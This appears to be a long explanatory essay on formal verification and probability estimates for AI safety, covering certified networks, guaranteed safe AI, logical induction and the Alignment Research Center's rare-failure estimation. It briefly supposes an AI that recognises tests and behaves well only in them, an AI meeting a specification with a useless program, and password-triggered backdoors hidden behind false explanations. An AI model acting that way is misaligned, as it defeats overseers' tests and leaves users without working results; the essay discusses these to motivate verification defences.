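Neural networks trained to be easy to certify are less accurate. One benchmark in the contest uses such networks on a standard set of small photographs with ten possible labels. The best network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range labelled 83.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove for 66.0% of all the photographs that the network would still give the correct label after any such change. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled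 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of these photographs correctly, but without any guarantee.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems. Their approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which determines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

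The case for this approach is strongest when testing is unreliable. An AI that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, but it can't make a false statement provable. People could also use an AI they don't trust to search for the proofs, because a simple checker would catch any mistake in them. And if a single failure would be a disaster, discovering faults after deployment is too late.

The main objection is that a proof is only as good as its specification and world model. The warehouse proof assumes that no order exceeds 10 units. If an order for 11 units arrives when stock is at 10, the program ships it and stock falls to −1, even though every line of the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" argues that the most serious threats from AI involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough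 for a proof to guarantee much.

The verification contest has small versions of this problem. In one benchmark, verifiers must determine whether a controller keeps a drone stable, and the winner settled all 80 questions. But the proofs represent the drone with a small neural network that imitates the equations of flight, so they don't cover any differences between that network and a real drone. A proof can also differ from the network as it actually runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. An output very close to a limit may therefore be acceptable in the proof and unacceptable on the machine.

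Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if, like an interval, it covers everything that might happen and more. For example, a model that allowed for orders of up to 20 units would have exposed the weakness in the warehouse program. But a model this cautious also causes false alarms. If an AI sends messages to people, a model in which readers might do anything at all would cover the truth, but no message would be provably harmless, so the AI could never send one. For any message to be approved, the model has to exclude some reactions, and whether people ever react in those ways is a question for psychology.

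The approach therefore seems most promising where engineers already have well-tested models and can define the forbidden event exactly, as with a power grid or a computer that runs untrusted code. It helps much less with "never harm humans", because we have neither an exact definition of harm nor a well-tested model.

### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, works as specified. The proof covered 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools.

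AI is quickly reducing the work that such proofs take. In October 2026, AI models wrote computer-checked proofs for three record-breaking Turing machines, and the proofs all appeared within eleven days. AI can write verifiers too. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created the verifier Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 contest, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and lost no points for wrong answers. An earlier verifier from the same research group came eleventh. These examples don't show how much work a proof for a large piece of software would now take, but they suggest that the 20 person-years for seL4 are no longer a good guide.

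Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people decide what to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI for a warehouse program and a proof that stock never falls below zero. The AI could supply a program that refuses every order and adds 20 units each time. Any checker would accept the trivial proof, but the warehouse would never ship anything. An AI can help find loopholes like this one before anyone relies on the specification. The company still has to decide which programs it would accept, and somebody has to find out how large the orders get.

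## Assigning probabilities to unproved consequences

Suppose a value specification gives an agent 1 point if the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7, and nothing otherwise. A short program would compute the score, but no computer will ever finish running it. The agent can still act sensibly by giving a 7 a probability of 1/10, since it has no reason to favour any of the ten digits. It should then accept a guaranteed 0.2 points instead of the chance at 1 point.

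The agent can also calculate how much it would gain from knowing the digit. Suppose the digit is a nearer one that it could compute in a month. If it knew the digit, it would keep the bet when the digit is a 7 and take the guaranteed points otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 points. Without knowing, it gets 0.2. Knowing the digit is therefore worth at most 0.08 points, and the agent should not compute it if spending a month on it would lose more points than that.

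Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Standard probability theory doesn't allow it, even though acting on it seems like common sense.

### Why probability theory has no room for this

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the program's input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we can resolve our uncertainty only by looking at the coin. But the program may instead calculate whether some late digit of pi is even, and then we could work out the answer by thinking alone.

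Probability theory works well for the coin, but one of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the definition of pi, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and it must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the statement's probability must be 0 by the same reasoning. The only permitted probabilities are therefore 0 and 1, and an agent has to calculate the digit to know which is correct.

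The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell a losing bet to any agent that hasn't. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. This is a reason to be careful about betting with someone who may have computed the digit, but it doesn't make 1/10 an irrational price.

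In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule, under which B has to be at least as probable as A only once the agent has proved that A implies B. The logician Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that an agent's probabilities need to be consistent with each other only within the limited set of sentences it is reasoning about. These weaker rules permit a probability of 1/10 for the digit, but they also permit 9/10, which a useful theory should rule out.

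### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each sentence in some formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and each day the agent publishes a price for every share. Meanwhile, a slow process lists theorems. On day n, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that takes the day number, n, and produces a rule for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. It must produce the rule in time polynomial in n.

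Some shares never pay out because nobody ever proves or refutes their sentence. A trader's holdings therefore have a separate value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

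Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the theorem appears on the list, and after that it makes 50 cents a day for certain, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. If "Antihydra halts" costs 20 cents and "Antihydra never halts" costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth $10 either way. The prices of the two sentences must therefore eventually add up to about $1, even if no proof about Antihydra ever appears.

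In general terms, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that any efficient method of spotting a pattern in logic can be turned into a trader, and that this trader will make money if the prices never come to reflect the pattern.

### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Traders react to the prices, so the agent has to account for their reactions when it sets prices. This could be impossible. For example, if a trader buys the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any price of 50 cents or above, it makes money whatever the price is.

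Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring trades to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. If a trader buys at every price, the agent can charge $1, the most a share can pay. A fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many sentences at once.

Their algorithm has three steps.

1. List all efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit.
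2. Combine them into a single large trader. For each trader k and each budget of b dollars, include a version that can never lose more than b, with its trades scaled down by a factor of 2^(k+b). All these versions together can then lose at most $2.
3. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, so trying one list of fractions after another eventually finds them.

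The combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the gains of its scaled-down version would still grow without limit, and the others could lose at most $2, so the combined trader's gains would grow without limit too. That contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could profit each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems are priced at $1, refutable sentences are priced at $0, and the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

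The prices can be right long before a proof appears. Suppose a program takes 2^(2^n) steps to reply to message number n, and no reply reveals the code to a safe. Running the program proves this for any given message, but soon takes far too long. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, from some day on, the price on day n of "reply n does not reveal the code" will be above 99 cents. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and profit when the proofs arrived. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be correct.

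For digits of pi that are too distant to compute in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which represents a probability of 1/10. The theorem assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out digits that are 7s more or less often than a tenth of the time. Once the slow process computes a digit, the price of the claim about it moves to $0 or $1.

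The probabilities are also calibrated in a certain sense. Among the sentences assigned a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that this percentage converges as the list grows. It might not converge if, for example, one digit of pi determines whether the next ten sentences are all true or all false, another determines the next hundred, another the next thousand, and so on. An agent that can't predict the digits should assign every sentence a probability of 50%, but it will look badly calibrated after each long run of true or false sentences.

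### Sentences that the axioms can't settle

If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. It can't fall to $0, because if it kept falling towards $0, a trader with $1 could exploit the market. The trader would spend 50 cents on a share when the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it is below 25 cents, and so on. It would collect more and more shares without ever spending more than $1, and no theorem would ever rule out all of them paying.

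If ZFC is consistent, the agent that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and opens the safe if it finds one will never open the safe. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic can never rule out that the agent will open it, so the probability it assigns to "the agent opens the safe eventually" stays above some fixed positive number. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "the agent opens the safe within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n increases.

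Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent's probability for a true general statement should approach 1 as the agent checks more and more of its infinitely many cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy this condition if its beliefs also become logically consistent in the limit. For some rules of the form "never do X", then, such a method's probability that the rule will always be kept won't approach 1, even if the rule is never broken.

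### The expected value of a computation

A value specification usually supplies a number rather than a true or false sentence, and this number may be the output of a long computation. Suppose the specification defines the verdict X as a number between 0 and 1. On day n, Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value as

(1/n) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/n) + P(X > 2/n) + ... + P(X > (n−1)/n)]

where P is the price that day. For example, suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.5" and "X > 0.75" are 90, 70, 40 and 20 cents. The expected value is then (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55. The formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, even if the agent hasn't yet worked out that X can have only one value.

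These expected values converge over time, and the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values. For example, if a verdict is the average of two other verdicts, its expected value approaches the average of theirs. An agent also learns to match its current estimates to the ones it expects to make later, so if it expects to rate a plan at 0.8 tomorrow, it comes to rate the plan at 0.8 today.

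The axioms have to prove that the description of X picks out exactly one number, but nobody has to be able to compute that number. In Christiano's proposal, the AI's goal is a utility function that a simulated person would choose after unlimited thought. If we add a default value in case the person never finishes, the axioms can prove that each outcome has exactly one utility, and a logical inductor can give that utility an expected value without running the simulation.

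An agent can also trust its later beliefs, although by Löb's theorem it can't in general prove that whatever it proves is true. Roughly, it learns to give a statement a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later be more than 95% sure of that statement.

The inductor can also handle statements about its own prices. Suppose an agent opens the safe on day n exactly when the inductor's price that day for "the agent opens the safe on day n" is below 50 cents. As n grows, the price approaches 50 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will be on.

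### How long until the beliefs are good?

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To check a single list of prices for 100 sentences, it goes through all 2^100 ways of making them true or false, and it may have to check an enormous number of lists.

Even with a faster algorithm, most of the guarantees would apply only in the long run. The theorem about secret replies doesn't specify the day on which the prices become reliable, and it allows any finite number of mistakes. If we replaced all of an inductor's prices on day 23 with 0, it would still satisfy the definition. So if an agent keeps the code secret in reply to every message except one, the theorems don't guarantee that the inductor will price the exception correctly in time.

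No program can calculate in general how long to wait for a price to get close to its final value, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The price of "this program halts" approaches $1 if the program halts, and otherwise settles below $1 by at least an amount we can calculate from the sentence's length. If we knew when the price would be close enough to its final value, we could therefore tell whether the program halts.

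Logical induction also doesn't determine how to make decisions, including which calculations are worth doing, such as whether to spend a month computing a digit of pi. Comparing actions is difficult too, because an agent's own program determines what it will do. If the agent is going to take the left road, then "I take the right road" is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. People can sensibly discuss what would happen if they acted differently, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim to have explained how an agent should reason about this.

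More practical designs estimate these probabilities with a trained model. The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) can assign probabilities to statements about its own ideal answer to a question. The data and the question determine that answer, but the predictor has limited computing power, so it gives these statements probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose its quick answers are within 0.02 of the ideal ones 99% of the time, and it gives a quick answer of 0.10 to some question. It can then be about 99% confident that the ideal answer is between 0.08 and 0.12. This is much easier to use than a market in sentences, but someone has to establish that the 0.02 error holds for the kinds of questions that matter.

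### Putting off the button forever

The button from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does, shows how an agent using logical induction could postpone a task forever, as Demski warns. Suppose that pressing also takes some effort, which costs 1 point if the agent does it today but only 0.9 if it does it tomorrow. Pressing today is worth 9. If the agent gives a probability q to pressing it tomorrow and otherwise expects never to press it, waiting is worth

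9.1q − 10(1 − q)

which is more than 9 if q is above about 99.5%. An agent that is 99.6% sure therefore waits. The next day it faces the same choice, and if it is still 99.6% sure that it will press the button later, it waits again.

Logical induction doesn't guarantee that the agent will discover its mistake. If the agent never presses the button, no finite number of days proves this, and the axioms may not prove it either. The price of "I press the button eventually" can then settle at 99.6 cents. Stranger still, the theorem about the safe applies here too, so the agent comes to expect that it won't press the button in the next trillion days, or in any other period that a program can calculate. (It would then have even more reason to wait, since effort in the distant future costs almost nothing.)

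Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers. Peano arithmetic can't rule out numbers larger than every number we could reach by counting from 0. The agent's beliefs are consistent because its axioms don't rule out its pressing the button on a day with such a number. But a press on that day wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants the button pressed.

If the benefit of waiting shrank towards 0, however, an agent that knew what pressing the button was worth would eventually press it, because the price of a false and unprovable sentence stays below $1 by some fixed amount. A deadline would also help. If the goal is to press the button by day 1,000, the agent can check whether it has done so, and on day 1,000 it can no longer assume that it will press the button later. This supports Kosoy's preference for computable utility functions, though a deadline changes what the agent is trying to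 achieve.

### Presuming independence

The earlier calculation of how unlikely Antihydra is to halt treats whether each value of h is odd or even as a separate coin toss. It is neither a proof nor the output of a market of traders. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu used the term "presumption of independence" for this habit of multiplying probabilities as if events were unrelated, then revising the result when someone points out a connection. They asked whether there is a general method for doing this well, which researchers now call heuristic estimation.

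The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, wants to use such estimates to measure how often an AI model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, so the detector acts as the value specification. Developers could then train the model to make catastrophes less likely, but if catastrophes are very rare, random tests will almost never find one.

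Suppose the detector flags an output only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by testing random inputs would take about 10^18 tests, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. But if a single password triggers all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well it searches for connections between the conditions.

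The center's hope that we can find the important connections rests on a no-coincidence principle. The mathematician Timothy Gowers put forward the informal version, that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems equally likely to output 0 or 1, but outputs 1 only 49% of the time. With 2^100 possible inputs, this would almost never happen by chance, so the circuit must have structure that explains it. Perhaps it ignores all but the first ten bits, and happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings.

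Neyman proposed an exact version in 2025, about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. In a random circuit, about 2^n of the inputs ending in n zeros would produce an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that if a circuit has no such inputs, there is a short explanation that a fast checker will accept. The checker must reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits but may wrongly accept one for the rest, so an explanation in this sense is weaker than a proof.

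### Matching the accuracy of random tests

The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation about as long as the network itself that lets an estimator do at least as well as random tests in the same amount of time. For example, in the time it takes to run the network 10,000 times, the estimator's typical error should be no larger than the error from 10,000 random tests. The explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, so the estimator has to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

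The estimator must also work by deduction from the network's structure. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with n input bits, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs the estimator tries. The estimator must then answer 100/2^n, because it has found no reason why the network should output 1 on the other inputs. Random sampling would instead give an estimate close to 1.

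Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported methods that compete with random tests on several mathematical problems that have no trained parts. One problem was to estimate the chance that a random arrow points to the correct side of every plane in a large random set. Another was to estimate how often random switch settings satisfy a random list of rules like those in the 50-switch puzzle.

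Researchers had also tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center reported that methods using a model's internals did better than plain random sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

### What happened with random networks

Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of such networks without running any inputs through them. For example, if the input to a single ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by random sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, takes about 3,400 samples.

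In a larger network, the method works through the layers one at a time. It keeps track of the average value of each unit and how pairs of units vary together, and more detailed versions also track how groups of three or four units depart from a bell curve. These descriptions are only approximate, but in a wide network each unit adds up many inputs, which makes its sum close to a bell curve. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method can reach a given small error about n times faster than random tests, where n is the number of units in each layer. (The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLUs are not.)

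They then tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion random inputs to find the right answers. Their best methods were around 1,000 times more efficient than random tests with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than random tests. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but most of the current software's running time is overhead.

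The advantage was larger for rare events. In one experiment, the network's last step checked whether a value was above 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random tests would usually have found no such event. The method still beat every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

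If 5,695 random tests find no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,900 for any network. The new method can give a far lower estimate, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over networks with random weights. It doesn't guarantee a good estimate for a particular network, least of all a trained one.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate one with 16, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates become less accurate once training starts changing the weights, and they describe trained networks as a key challenge. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models, includes one with just 432 parameters, and the center would consider it a major breakthrough to do as well as random testing on that model. The methods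 are therefore a long way from estimating rare failures in a large language model.

The center is trying to improve its methods for random networks through a public contest. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, later rounds will offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

### What a probability of conformity is good for

Suppose an agent earns its owner 10 points if it conforms to its specification and loses them 5,000 points if it doesn't. If the probability of a violation is 0.1%, using the agent is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99 points on average, so the owner should use it. A calculation certain to settle the question would raise the average to 9.99, because the owner would then use the agent only if it conformed. The calculation is therefore worth 5 points to the owner. If a violation lost the owner 20,000 points, the same probability would be a reason to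 leave the agent switched off.

This kind of probability is different from a failure rate. If an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, a million runs will include about a thousand failures. But if 0.1% expresses uncertainty about whether a program breaks its rule in a particular situation, a million identical copies in that situation will either all follow the rule or all break it. Running a million copies instead of one doesn't make a violation more likely, but if the program does break its rule, there will be a million violations. An owner who can survive one violation but not a million should use several different programs or wait for a proof.

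A probability estimate also becomes less trustworthy when it is used to choose agents. Suppose a developer estimates the probability of a violation for a million agents and picks the one with the lowest estimate. That agent may be unusually safe or may have an unusually inaccurate estimate. Training a network to lower its own estimate creates the same problem. Wu and colleagues expect that estimators will need access to the training process to deal with this. A valid proof that an agent conforms remains valid however many other agents the developer tried first.

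A buyer who distrusts the supplier has a further reason to ask for a proof. In the Alignment Research Center's approach, the estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. The center argues that this is acceptable if the explanation comes from a process that observed the network's training, because the estimates can then be accurate on average. But a dishonest supplier could provide a false explanation that hides a backdoor. Proof-carrying code avoids this because a false proof fails the buyer's check.
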